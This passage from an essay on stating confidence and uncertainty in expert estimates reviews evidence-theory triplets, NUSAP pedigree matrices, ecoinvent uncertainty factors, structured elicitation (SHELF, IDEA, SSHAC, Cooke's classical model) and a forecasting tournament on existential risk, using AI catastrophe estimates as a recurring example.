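Belief and plausibility are technical terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The gap between them is the share of ignorance, which is 3/6 for the die. Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, I is ignorance, and the three add up to one. If a star counts as the catastrophe, the die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

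Triplets can express differences that a single probability does not show. Lohn gives the example of two experts whose triplets, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], both correspond to a 25% probability of catastrophe. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, and the second knows almost nothing. Plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

The conversion to a probability is less convincing. Lohn's formula, p = C/(C + N), ignores I. For the die it gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3, which is correct. But Lohn also says that ignorance acts like a uniform prior of 0.5, which would mean giving half of the unknown share to stars. That yields 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, so the formula and the explanation give different results for his own example.

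The formula fails for another of his triplets, [0.2, 0, 0.8], which he assigns to an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. It gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0) = 1, which makes catastrophe certain even though the expert is 80% ignorant. Using the formula means assuming that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones, so someone who has seen only one side, with a star on it, would conclude that every side has a star. Giving half of the ignorance to catastrophe would produce 60%, which isn't absurd but is three times the expert's original figure.

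Combining experts' estimates is also difficult, because the result depends on what the rest of each expert's belief represents. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest is ignorance for both, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is belief that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule of evidence theory gives about 4%. Both calculations treat the experts as independent, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers. Lohn has a separate method for shared evidence, and admits that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

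The die example also makes ignorance look easier to measure than it is, because anyone can count three unseen sides out of six. For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they know, but nobody knows how much information is needed. An answer of "30%" only adds a second number that is as hard to trace as the first. The two extra questions are still worth asking, and an expert can answer them in words, by listing the evidence on each side, without inventing a triplet.

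### Meanings that survive

The Bayesian objection succeeds against using "confidence" as a second probability for the same claim. Other uses convey something that the probability doesn't, provided that authors say which one they mean. The table gives invented examples of what an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might write for each use.

| Meaning of "confidence" | Does it add anything? | What the expert could write |
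|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | No | – |
| Trust in one study's result | Yes, if the expert's own probability is also there | "The model gives 3%, but it ignores accidents, so I say 10%." |
| Weight of evidence | Yes | "I rely on two sets of safety tests. The rest is my prior." |
| Resilience | Yes | "Next year's tests will probably take me to 2%, but there is a one in six chance that they take me to 50%." |
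| Range of reasonable opinion | Yes | "Well-informed colleagues say anything from 1 to 40%." |
| Support for a probability range | Yes, but comparing panels requires a common scale | "8 to 12% with medium confidence, 3 to 30% with high confidence." |
| Share of ignorance | Only if someone can count what is missing | "We have tested three of the six systems." |

A single word can't convey all these kinds of confidence. An expert may have plenty of evidence for an estimate that next month's experiment could still change. Confidence is then high in one sense and low in another, and "medium" would describe neither. The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, and these ratings roughly match two rows of the table, weight of evidence and range of reasonable opinion.

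## NUSAP and the pedigree matrix

The IPCC's evidence and agreement ratings apply to a whole finding, but many findings are calculated from a mix of careful measurements and guesses. In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published NUSAP, a notation that rates each number separately. The Dutch environment agency adopted it, and databases on the environmental effects of products use a modified version.

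### Five parts of a number

NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The table shows the notation applied to an estimate of how much solvent vapour escaped from paint in the Netherlands in 1998. The vapour consists of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which contribute to smog.

| Part | What it records | Paint example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 52 |
| Unit | The unit, with a date or place if needed | thousand tonnes of VOCs, Netherlands, 1998 |
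| Spread | How inexact the number is | ±15% |
| Assessment | A judgment of its reliability | "probably a little low" (invented) |
| Pedigree | Scores for how people produced it | see below |

According to PBL, the Dutch environment agency, the numeral can be deliberately vague. For example, "a million" usually doesn't mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The assessment covers doubts that the spread leaves out, such as whether an estimate is optimistic. Physicists similarly report a systematic error alongside the random one, although PBL warns that they can estimate the systematic error well only in retrospect.

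*Pedigree* is a set of scores for how a number was produced and how strong its basis is. A number can have a narrow spread but a poor pedigree, for instance if five experts give nearly the same answer because they copied it from one another.

### The matrix

Experts score a number by choosing a level in each column of a *pedigree matrix*. This one, for emission data, comes from PBL, with slightly shortened wording.

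| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Methodological rigour | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the desired quantity | Controlled experiments, large samples measured directly | Best practice in a well-established discipline | Against independent measurements of the same variable over a long domain |
| 3 | Good fit or measure | Field data, uncontrolled experiments, small samples measured directly | Reliable, common method, or best practice in an immature discipline | Against independent measurements of a closely related variable over a shorter period |
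| 2 | Well correlated, but not the same thing | Modelled or derived data, indirect measurements | Acceptable method, limited consensus on reliability | Against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weak correlation | Educated guess, rule of thumb | Preliminary method, unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

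A proxy is something people measure in place of the quantity they want to know. Suppose a town estimates its number of dogs from sales of dog food. Complete sales records would earn a high score for empirical basis, but the proxy score might be 2 because large dogs eat more than small ones. If nobody has ever counted the dogs, validation gets 0, as it would for a probability of human extinction from AI.

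### From scores to the diagnostic diagram

The paint estimate comes from a calculation with 14 inputs. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* (van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues) examines these inputs through interviews with experts. Sales figures came from an association of paint producers, and import figures from the national statistics office. The solvent content of imported paint was an assumption, and the amount of thinner painters added was a guess.

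Each interview began with a warning about common errors such as overconfidence. The expert then discussed the strengths and weaknesses of each input, scored it on the four criteria, and gave a probability distribution for its value. These are the published scores for four of the inputs.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
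| Sales, do-it-yourself sector | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner use, do-it-yourself sector | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

*Strength* is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, here 16. For the VOC content of imported paint, that gives (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0)/16, or 0.28, which the researchers rounded to 0.3.

A weak input matters only if it affects the result. To measure each input's effect, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from the experts' distributions and calculates the total. About 95% of the totals fell within 15% of the average. The simulation also showed how much each input contributed to the variance of the total.

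The *diagnostic diagram* plots these contributions on the vertical axis against strength on the horizontal axis, with strong inputs on the left and weak ones on the right. Inputs in the top right corner, the danger zone, are both influential and weak. The VOC content of imported paint was the most problematic input. Thinner use in the do-it-yourself sector has an even lower strength, but the researchers didn't flag it as important, presumably because it hardly changes the total.

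An input in the top left corner is influential but rests on strong evidence. Annual rainfall might be one, if a town has measured it well for a century and the spread in its values comes from real variation between years. Better research wouldn't narrow that spread, whereas testing imported paint could reduce the uncertainty about the paint.

The diagram also shows how far to trust the ±15%. That range depends on the experts' distributions, and one of the most influential is for an input with almost no evidence behind it. A reader who saw only "52,000 tonnes, ±15%" could not know this.

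### A model with 300 inputs

*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) concludes from four case studies that NUSAP works for complex models as well as simple calculations. One demanding case was TIMER, an energy model with about 300 inputs that researchers used for IPCC emission scenarios.

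The researchers could not interview experts about all 300 inputs, so they first varied each one between half and one and a half times its normal value to find those that most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. They kept these and the inputs that a modeller had named as doubtful, 39 in all, and sorted them into 18 groups. At a workshop, 19 experts discussed the groups and then scored them individually. The researchers added a fifth criterion, theoretical understanding, because the theory of how energy systems develop was still young.

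Three inputs came close to the danger zone:

- how economies shift between types of activity
- the population scenario
- how much energy efficiency improves regardless of prices

The researchers caution that a weak input may fall outside the zone because the model represents a poorly understood process badly. A better version might give that process far more influence. An input's vertical position therefore depends partly on the model that the exercise is supposed to test.

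Experts often disagreed about the scores, and the researchers showed this in *kite diagrams*, which have one axis per criterion. Green extends from the centre to the lowest score that any expert gave, amber from there to the highest, and the rest is red. If six experts' validation scores for an input range from 1 to 3, the amber band on the validation axis runs from 1 to 3. The diagram shows how much the experts disagreed, which a single IPCC confidence level does not.

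### Scoring assumptions

Some of the most important choices in a calculation are assumptions rather than numbers. For its national outlooks, the Dutch agency linked several models, feeding the output of one into the next, and analysts had to make many assumptions to fit them together. Van der Sluijs and colleagues built a second matrix for such assumptions, with levels from 0 to 2. The table leaves out the middle level.

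| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Few would |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Few would |
| Alternatives | Hardly any available | Ample choice |
| Limits of time and money | Hardly affected the choice | Without them, a totally different assumption |
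| Analyst's views and interests | Hardly affect the choice | Affect the choice |
| Influence on results | Only local | Greatly determines the final result |

Testing the effect of an assumption can require building a new model, so experts estimated the effect themselves. They exchanged arguments about each score but didn't have to agree.

One of the outlook's indicators was the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone. The researchers found 24 assumptions behind it, and workshop participants picked 14 for scoring. Two of the weakest links were the assumptions that background ozone would stay constant for 30 years and that the indicator's only source of uncertainty was the relative risk, which is how much more often people fall ill or die when exposed to ozone. If the second assumption is wrong, the published range is too narrow, and no simulation that varied only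 the relative risk could have revealed it.

Analysts still use the method this way. *Extended peer community finds limited epistemic justification for key assumptions* (Linga, Aguiló-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) applies it to global models of how much water farmers take for irrigation. Linga and colleagues collected 100 assumptions from about 50 papers and asked 11 scientists and five irrigators to rank them by influence and assess the top ten. The scientists named irrigated area, irrigation efficiency and water availability as the main drivers of the estimates. Modellers often represent each of these with a single dataset. Both groups placed these assumptions in the danger zone. Sixteen people is a small sample, but the agreement between irrigators and scientists is reassuring because they know the subject from different sides.

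### Problems with the scores

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes a trial of NUSAP by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Seven experts scored three inputs to an assessment of whether European children who ate a lot of chocolate made with contaminated Chinese milk powder could exceed the safe intake of melamine, an industrial chemical. They rated the safe intake as the strongest input and consumption of Chinese chocolate as the weakest. The trial was short, and EFSA treats its results as only indicative.

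The experts differed in how they understood the criteria and their levels. "Influence" was also ambiguous, because it can mean the effect of a small change in an input or the effect of its whole plausible range. An input that barely matters when it is off by 1% may matter most if it could be off by a factor of ten. EFSA's remedy is precise definitions and training before scoring, which reduces the problem but makes the method more expensive.

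A deeper objection is that averaging the scores assumes equal steps between levels. The levels have an order, but nothing shows that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose input A scores 4, 1, 1 and 1, and input B scores 2 on all four criteria. B looks stronger, with 8 points against 7. If the top level were worth 6 points instead of 4, A would rank higher, with 9 points against 8, even though the experts' judgments were the same.

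EFSA combined scores using medians instead of averages. It concedes that this has no theoretical basis and produces a scale without a defined meaning, but still considers the result usable as a relative measure of strength. That seems right for some comparisons. In the paint study, the VOC content of imported paint scored lower than the amount of imported paint on all four criteria, so it is weaker whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. Comparing the VOC content with thinner use in the do-it-yourself sector is less secure, because one has the better empirical basis and the other the better method.

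Averages can also hide a serious gap. Sales figures for two of the five paint sectors had a strength of 0.7 despite scoring 0 for validation. Van der Sluijs and colleagues solved this by publishing the separate scores, which is simpler than devising a better formula.

The criteria used for paint emissions don't suit every subject. NUSAP net, a website on the method, has separate matrices for research, environmental models and radioactive contamination of milk, among others. Users can adapt the matrices freely, but then a strength of 0.6 in one field may not mean the same as 0.6 in another. Strengths are most useful for comparing inputs within one calculation, where everyone has used the same matrix.

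A weak pedigree also doesn't show whether a number is too high or too low. Imported paint, for example, could contain more or less solvent than the analysts assumed. An expert can write "optimistic" or "pessimistic" as the assessment in the notation, but the diagnostic diagram leaves this out. Adding up the scores also doesn't give the combined effect of several weak inputs, which might cancel or reinforce one another. EFSA therefore recommends NUSAP mainly for deciding which uncertainties to analyse with other methods.

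### Turning pedigree scores into variances

A *life-cycle assessment* adds up the environmental effects of a product, often from raw materials to disposal. It needs many figures, such as the electricity required to make a kilogram of aluminium, and analysts take most of them from databases. Often nobody has measured how much a figure varies. Since its second version, the widely used database ecoinvent has given such figures an estimated spread, calculated from their pedigree scores.

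Its matrix has five criteria, each scored from 1 for the best data to 5 for the worst, the reverse of the Dutch scale. Each score corresponds to an uncertainty factor, often expressed as a *geometric standard deviation* (GSD). About 95% of values lie between the central figure divided by GSD² and the central figure multiplied by GSD².

Qin, Cucurachi and Suh (2020), in *Perceived uncertainties of characterization in LCA*, asked 47 practitioners what GSD they would assign to each score. The next table uses their average answers to calculate the uncertainty of an invented figure of 100 kWh. The averages are corrected for the respondents' tendency to overestimate known spreads.

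| Criterion | What the analyst knows | Score | GSD | (ln GSD)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An industry expert's estimate | 4 | 1.32 | 0.0771 |
| Completeness | Representative of enough sites | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Age | Eight years old | 3 | 1.18 | 0.0274 |
| Place | An area with similar production | 3 | 1.16 | 0.0220 |
| Technology | The same process and company | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the errors are independent and lognormally distributed, the variances in the last column can be added. They sum to 0.1265, and the square root of that is 0.356, so the combined GSD is e^0.356, or 1.43. Its square is about 2, which gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 200 kWh.

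This calculation covers only the uncertainty that comes from using imperfect data, which *The application of the pedigree approach to the distributions foreseen in ecoinvent* (Muller, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) calls additional uncertainty. Ecoinvent combines it with a basic uncertainty that applies even to data with perfect scores. For example, *Assessment of the environmental impacts of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Mid-Sized Telescope* (2024) uses a basic factor of 1.05 for energy, materials and manufacturing but 2 for transport.

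Ecoinvent's conversion of pedigree scores into spread removes a distinction that NUSAP was designed to preserve. Funtowicz and Ravetz kept spread and pedigree separate because a number can rate well on one and badly on the other. In ecoinvent, a weak source automatically widens the spread but leaves the central value unchanged, even when the weakness suggests that the value is too high or too low. If factories become more efficient every year, a 15-year-old figure for their resource use is probably too high, but a poor score for age only widens the range around it.

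Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, report that the factors in the database's second version rested on expert judgment with no documented data behind them. They proposed estimating the factors from data, for instance by grouping datasets by age and comparing how much the values vary in each group. If recent data had a geometric standard deviation of 1.2 and old data had one of 1.5, the factor for old data would be 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. They used sources outside ecoinvent because testing the database against itself would have been circular.

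The procedure produced factors for nearly every score, which is an improvement. However, Ciroth and colleagues call these factors first results that may change, and they kept the old basic factors for the time being. They also found some descriptions in the matrix ambiguous, so two analysts could score the same data differently and get different variances.

Comparisons with real data suggest that the ranges have tended to be too narrow. Qin and colleagues cite the work by Ciroth's team as evidence that ecoinvent's method underestimated uncertainty. They also cite a 2018 study by Yang and others, who used detailed regional data on major American crops and found a large underestimate of uncertainty for agricultural inputs.

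Practitioners are divided on using pedigree scores to estimate uncertainty. In the survey, 49% approved and 26% disapproved, and experienced respondents were more sceptical. Critics mostly objected to the lack of empirical support, while supporters pointed out that analysts often have nothing better. Only 47 of the 197 people invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

The method remains common. *UNCASExt* (2026), a framework for assessing environmental sustainability, lists it as one of the three typical approaches to uncertainty analysis. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) reports that mainstream databases and software still include it, and that ecoinvent acknowledges it needs further validation against measured data. The paper treats the conversion as a model whose assumptions can fail. It also mentions Bayesian methods, which let analysts revise a spread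 directly when new measurements arrive.

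## Evidence dossiers and recorded reasons in expert elicitation

Pedigree scores rate a number after someone has produced it, whereas in structured expert elicitation, organizers control how experts produce it. They fix the question, give every expert the same evidence, collect probabilities by a set procedure and record the reasons as they go.

EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is one of the most detailed manuals. It applies three methods to the same hypothetical problem, in which border inspectors find a new bacterium in imported food and regulators want to know how much it will multiply before the food reaches the buyer. The first method uses the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a free package of forms and software by statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley.

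### Choosing and defining the quantity

Full elicitation is too much work for every number in a risk model, so the EFSA working group gives each uncertain input a rough best estimate and a margin of error. It moves one input at a time to either end of its margin and notes how much the result changes. The group sends the inputs that change the result most to outside experts and keeps the rough values for the rest.

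The organizers then have to word the question so that experts can answer it from experience. The model needs a growth rate, but food inspectors think in levels of contamination. So the organizers ask experts to suppose that a consignment enters Europe with 100 units of bacteria per gram, and to estimate how many units per gram it will contain after one randomly chosen journey. Dividing the answer by 100 gives the rate.

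The words "single randomly chosen" mean that the experts' uncertainty has to include differences in journey length and temperature as well as their ignorance about the bacterium. An expert who had the average journey in mind would give too narrow a range, and nobody could detect the mistake from the numbers alone.

### What goes into the dossier

An *evidence dossier* is the shared file that experts receive before they make any judgments. In the EFSA example, it covers laboratory data on the bacterium's growth, the food's acidity and water content, transport times and temperatures, trade volumes, and the levels found at borders. The organizers also ask national authorities for further data and invite the experts to name anything missing.

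The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* is for workshops in which doctors estimate how long patients will survive beyond the end of a clinical trial.

| Part | What the organizers put there |
|---|---|
| Overview | The disease, the treatment, how the target patients differ from those in the trial, and what the judgments are for |
| Quantities of interest | The exact definition of everything the experts will estimate |
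| Evidence summary | A short guide to the rest of the dossier |
| Survival data | Results of the main trial |
| Supporting evidence | Other trials, in at most five bullet points each, and relevant evidence from elsewhere |
| Appendices | Who could join the trial, how doctors gave the treatment, how the drug works |

Experts use a checklist to review a draft dossier, checking among other things that the definitions are clear and that no key study is missing. The stated purpose is to reduce *availability bias*, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. Like other records, a dossier can't satisfy Carnap's requirement of total evidence, but the checklist helps experts look for gaps before the estimate is made, when they are still easy to fill.

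The template has no field for the quality of each study, so experts have to raise it in the SHELF workshop, where they are invited to comment on weak or conflicting evidence.

Readers often can't see the dossier. In *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025) found six published studies that used structured elicitation to estimate long-term survival. Four gave their experts a dossier, and one of those four published it. None of the six reported the experts' conflicts of interest. Forsyth and colleagues also examined four company submissions to NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service. None publicly explained how the company had chosen its experts.

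### Training and private judgments

A SHELF workshop produces two kinds of form. The first records who attended, their roles, expertise, declared interests and training, and the evidence they reviewed. It also has a field for the group's strengths and weaknesses. In the EFSA example, two of the four experts work for companies with a commercial interest in the food, and the group admits that none of them has direct knowledge of the quantity being estimated.

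Most experts have never expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution, so the workshop leader, called the elicitor, trains them first. An expert's *median* is the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The *quartiles* split each half again, so the truth has a one in four chance of being below the lower quartile and the same chance of being above the upper one. If an expert would rather bet on "above 200" than on "below 200", then 200 is too low to be that person's median. The group practises on a quantity the elicitor can look up, such as the area of the Mediterranean.

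When the experts review the evidence for the real question, they may discuss its quality but not which values are likely, because a number spoken aloud could anchor the others' estimates. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. After the group agrees on outer limits of 5 and 5,000, each expert writes down a median and quartiles.

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
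|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 350 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 1,500 |

The contamination starts at 100, so expert 3 thinks it is as likely to fall as to rise. Experts 1 and 2 think it has only a one in four chance of falling.

### From discussion to a recorded distribution

The experts now see one another's figures, under anonymous labels, and discuss why they differ. The second SHELF form records the main reasons. Expert 1 had assumed refrigerated transport but learns that most journeys are less controlled, so the figure of 200 was too low. Two specialist advisers make no estimates themselves, but one of them persuades experts 2 and 4 that their upper quartiles were too high.

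Next, the group chooses joint values to represent what an intelligent and impartial observer would believe after hearing all the experts, who don't have to agree with one another. The experts settle on a median of 275 units per gram and quartiles of 100 and 950. The elicitor fits a smooth curve to these values, but the experts find that it understates the risk of heavy contamination. They raise the median to 330 and accept the new curve, which gives a 10% chance of more than 2,330 units per gram.

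The form makes this estimate traceable and lets a critic find weak spots that the final distribution alone would not reveal. It gives no reason for the figure of 275, which is halfway between the two middle medians, 200 and 350, even though expert 1 no longer stood by the 200. The experts also seem to have raised the median mainly to stretch the upper end of the curve, which is an odd reason to change one's view of the midpoint.

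EFSA's full file also includes the selection procedure, the training material, anonymized reasons, the assumptions behind the result and any complaints from participants. EFSA can publish only a summary of this file in the risk assessment.

Giving experts a field for their reasons doesn't guarantee that they will fill it in well. In EFSA's example of the Delphi method, where experts answer written questionnaires in several rounds, one justification for an upper quartile is "Looking at my previous answers this should be right".

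### Reasons in the IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts also make private judgments before discussion. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these estimates by formula, so nobody has to negotiate a joint answer. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, criticize the IPCC for wanting consensus from groups of experts while offering little advice on how to reach it.

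In a test of the protocol, 76 participants working remotely in eight groups estimated 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish and the number of stranded turtles. Between the first and second rounds, they saw the other estimates, questioned each other's evidence and cleared up different readings of the questions. The combined group estimates were nearly always more accurate than those of individuals. Participants changed only about a quarter of their best estimates in the second round, but accuracy improved on two-thirds of the questions where they made changes.

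In IDEA, reasons mainly serve to improve the second estimate. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for researchers who study rare diseases, recommends showing the first estimates anonymously so that a senior colleague's view doesn't carry extra influence. The organizers decide whether the reasons are written down. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers how well African wildlife survives under different land uses, the organizers encouraged experts to comment on their estimates but didn't require it. Without written comments, a later reader can compare the two rounds of estimates to see who changed their mind, but can't tell why.

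### Whether a dossier anchors the experts

Hemming and colleagues gave their participants little background data. They worried that past figures would anchor people, so they included them only where the figures were public and necessary to make a question clear. Under the Sheffield template, by contrast, everyone sees the main results. Both approaches are meant to prevent bias, and it isn't obvious which is better.

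The worry about anchoring is reasonable. In one of the survival studies that Forsyth and colleagues reviewed, the dossier contained statistical projections of the survival rates the experts were asked to judge, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have biased the answers. But experts can still anchor when the data are left out, as participants in the reef study seem to have done on their own first estimates.

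There is little direct evidence on whether dossiers bring experts' estimates closer together. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of elicitation method. A good test would give the dossier to a random half of the experts and ask questions whose answers later become known. If the dossier group agreed more but was no more accurate, anchoring would be a likely explanation. Without known answers, as with AI catastrophe, researchers cannot tell whether experts agree because of shared knowledge or a shared anchor. A published dossier would at least let readers see which numbers could have served as anchors.

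### Earthquake hazard at nuclear sites

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground might shake once in 10,000 years or more, but no site has measurements going back that far. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used experts to estimate this hazard for sites in the central and eastern United States. Livermore's average estimates were often much higher.

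Livermore had kept each expert's input separate, so analysts could trace much of the gap between its estimates and the industry's to one of its five ground-motion specialists. The laboratory later questioned its experts again with better methods, and its 1993 estimates were lower and much closer to the industry's. If Livermore had recorded only the averages, analysts would not have known which judgments to reopen.

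The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) attributed the disagreement between the two studies mostly to their procedures rather than the science. In 1997, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the committee's guidance on uncertainty and the use of experts. The current version is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018). SSHAC studies come in four levels.

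| Level | Who makes the judgments | How they gather other views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Reads the literature |
| 2 | A small team | Also contacts the researchers behind the data and the competing models |
| 3 | A larger team | Holds workshops where those researchers present and defend their work |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own model | Holds similar workshops, and a facilitator combines the models |

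At Levels 3 and 4, a panel of *participatory reviewers* attends the workshops and comments while the team can still revise its work. The panel judges both the science and whether the team followed the procedure, and its closing letter is included in the final report. By contrast, the reviewers who doubted the IPCC's glacier claim could only submit comments.

The experts also have to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, including ones they don't favour, whereas someone giving a personal p(doom) reports only their own view. They usually do this with a *logic tree*, whose branches are alternative models with weights that add up to one. Here is an invented tree for the yearly chance of shaking that would damage a plant.

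| Model of the fault | Weight | Yearly chance | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00006 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.00006 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00010 |

The average is 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,500, and nearly half of it comes from model C, which the team trusts least. If new trenches across the fault ruled out model C, another team could delete that branch, rescale the other weights to two-thirds and one-third, and get about 1 in 7,500 without starting again.

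The documentation has to justify the branches and their weights and explain why the team rejected other models. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, published in 2012, includes tables that list the data the team reviewed and show how much it relied on each item. Readers can therefore see what the experts read but didn't use, which the endnotes in US intelligence reports don't show.

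Seismologists can usually agree on which models are defensible, because they share data and a theory of how faults work. A panel on AI catastrophe might find that defensible models give probabilities anywhere from under 1% to over 90%. A logic tree of those models would do little to settle the disagreement, but each branch would show what someone has to believe to reach a given number.

### Scoring the judges

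Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests the experts themselves. Alongside the real questions, experts answer *calibration questions* from their own field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. In a recent elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of these asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

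For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If their uncertainty is realistic, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability of a mismatch with these proportions at least as large as the one observed, if the expert's percentiles were right. The next table shows this score for two invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

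| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | – |
| Carla | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Dev | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.03 |

Seven of Dev's 20 answers fell outside his 90% ranges, when about two should have. An expert could avoid this by always giving very wide ranges, so the model multiplies statistical accuracy by a second score that rewards narrow ones. The product determines the expert's weight in the combined answer, and experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight. If Carla and Dev gave equally narrow ranges, Carla would get about 97% of the weight, or all of it with an accuracy cut-off of 0.05.

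Experts do badly on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 580 calibration questions and 530 experts. About three-quarters of them scored below 0.05. Chance can't explain the differences between the experts. When the researchers randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, the real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

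Weighting experts by their scores also seems to help. Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but that comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights. Cooke and colleagues ran a fairer test by setting the weights on about 80% of each study's questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 42 of the 49 studies. They were slightly worse on statistical accuracy but gave considerably narrower ranges.

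For single best guesses, having experts state their uncertainty reduces error a good deal, and weighting them by performance adds a little more. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% improvement, although a ratio of 1.65 means that errors shrink by about 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already shrinks them by about 32%.

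The weights given to experts in any one study can be unstable. A 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100%. They conclude that such tests support the method but not a particular set of weights.

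Calibration questions can also limit what goes into the dossier. EFSA wants at least ten for each field of expertise, and the organizers have to keep the data behind them out of the briefing so that experts can't look up the answers. If those data are crucial to the real question, the organizers should release them after the calibration round.

For some disasters, organizers can test experts on questions with known answers. Volcanoes and ice sheets both produce measurements for such questions, and scientists used the classical model throughout the long eruption on Montserrat. Colson and Cooke note that researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions they actually want answered. For human extinction from AI, organizers could test experts only on what EFSA calls *adjacent* questions, which cover neighbouring subjects. They might ask for the unpublished results of a safety test, or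 how many security incidents a laboratory had last year. An expert who does well on these probably knows how to express uncertainty about AI systems. It is much less clear that this skill extends to an unprecedented takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same doubt about forecasters with good records on elections.

A good score is also weak evidence that the argument behind a particular estimate is sound. Carla could be well calibrated on 20 questions and still overlook an important route to catastrophe when answering the next one. In its version of the method, EFSA therefore asks experts to give their reasons along with their percentiles.

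## Written rationales in tournaments on existential risk

In an elicitation workshop, a few experts explain their estimates to one another while an organizer fills in a form. Forecasting tournaments collect written reasons, called *rationales*, from far more people, many of whom aren't experts on the subject.

People who act on forecasts often want the reasons at least as much as the number. According to Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run forecasting tournaments, US intelligence agencies didn't build accurate crowd forecasts into their reporting, partly because decision-makers wanted to examine the explanations. He said this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview mostly about a tournament that tried to supply both forecasts and reasons.

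### Four stages and five million words

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and counts 169 participants. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because they had applied and could spare four months.

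The organizers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "extinction" as humanity dying out or falling below 5,000 people, and "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The participants' estimates were therefore comparable from the start, unlike those of Musk or Amodei.

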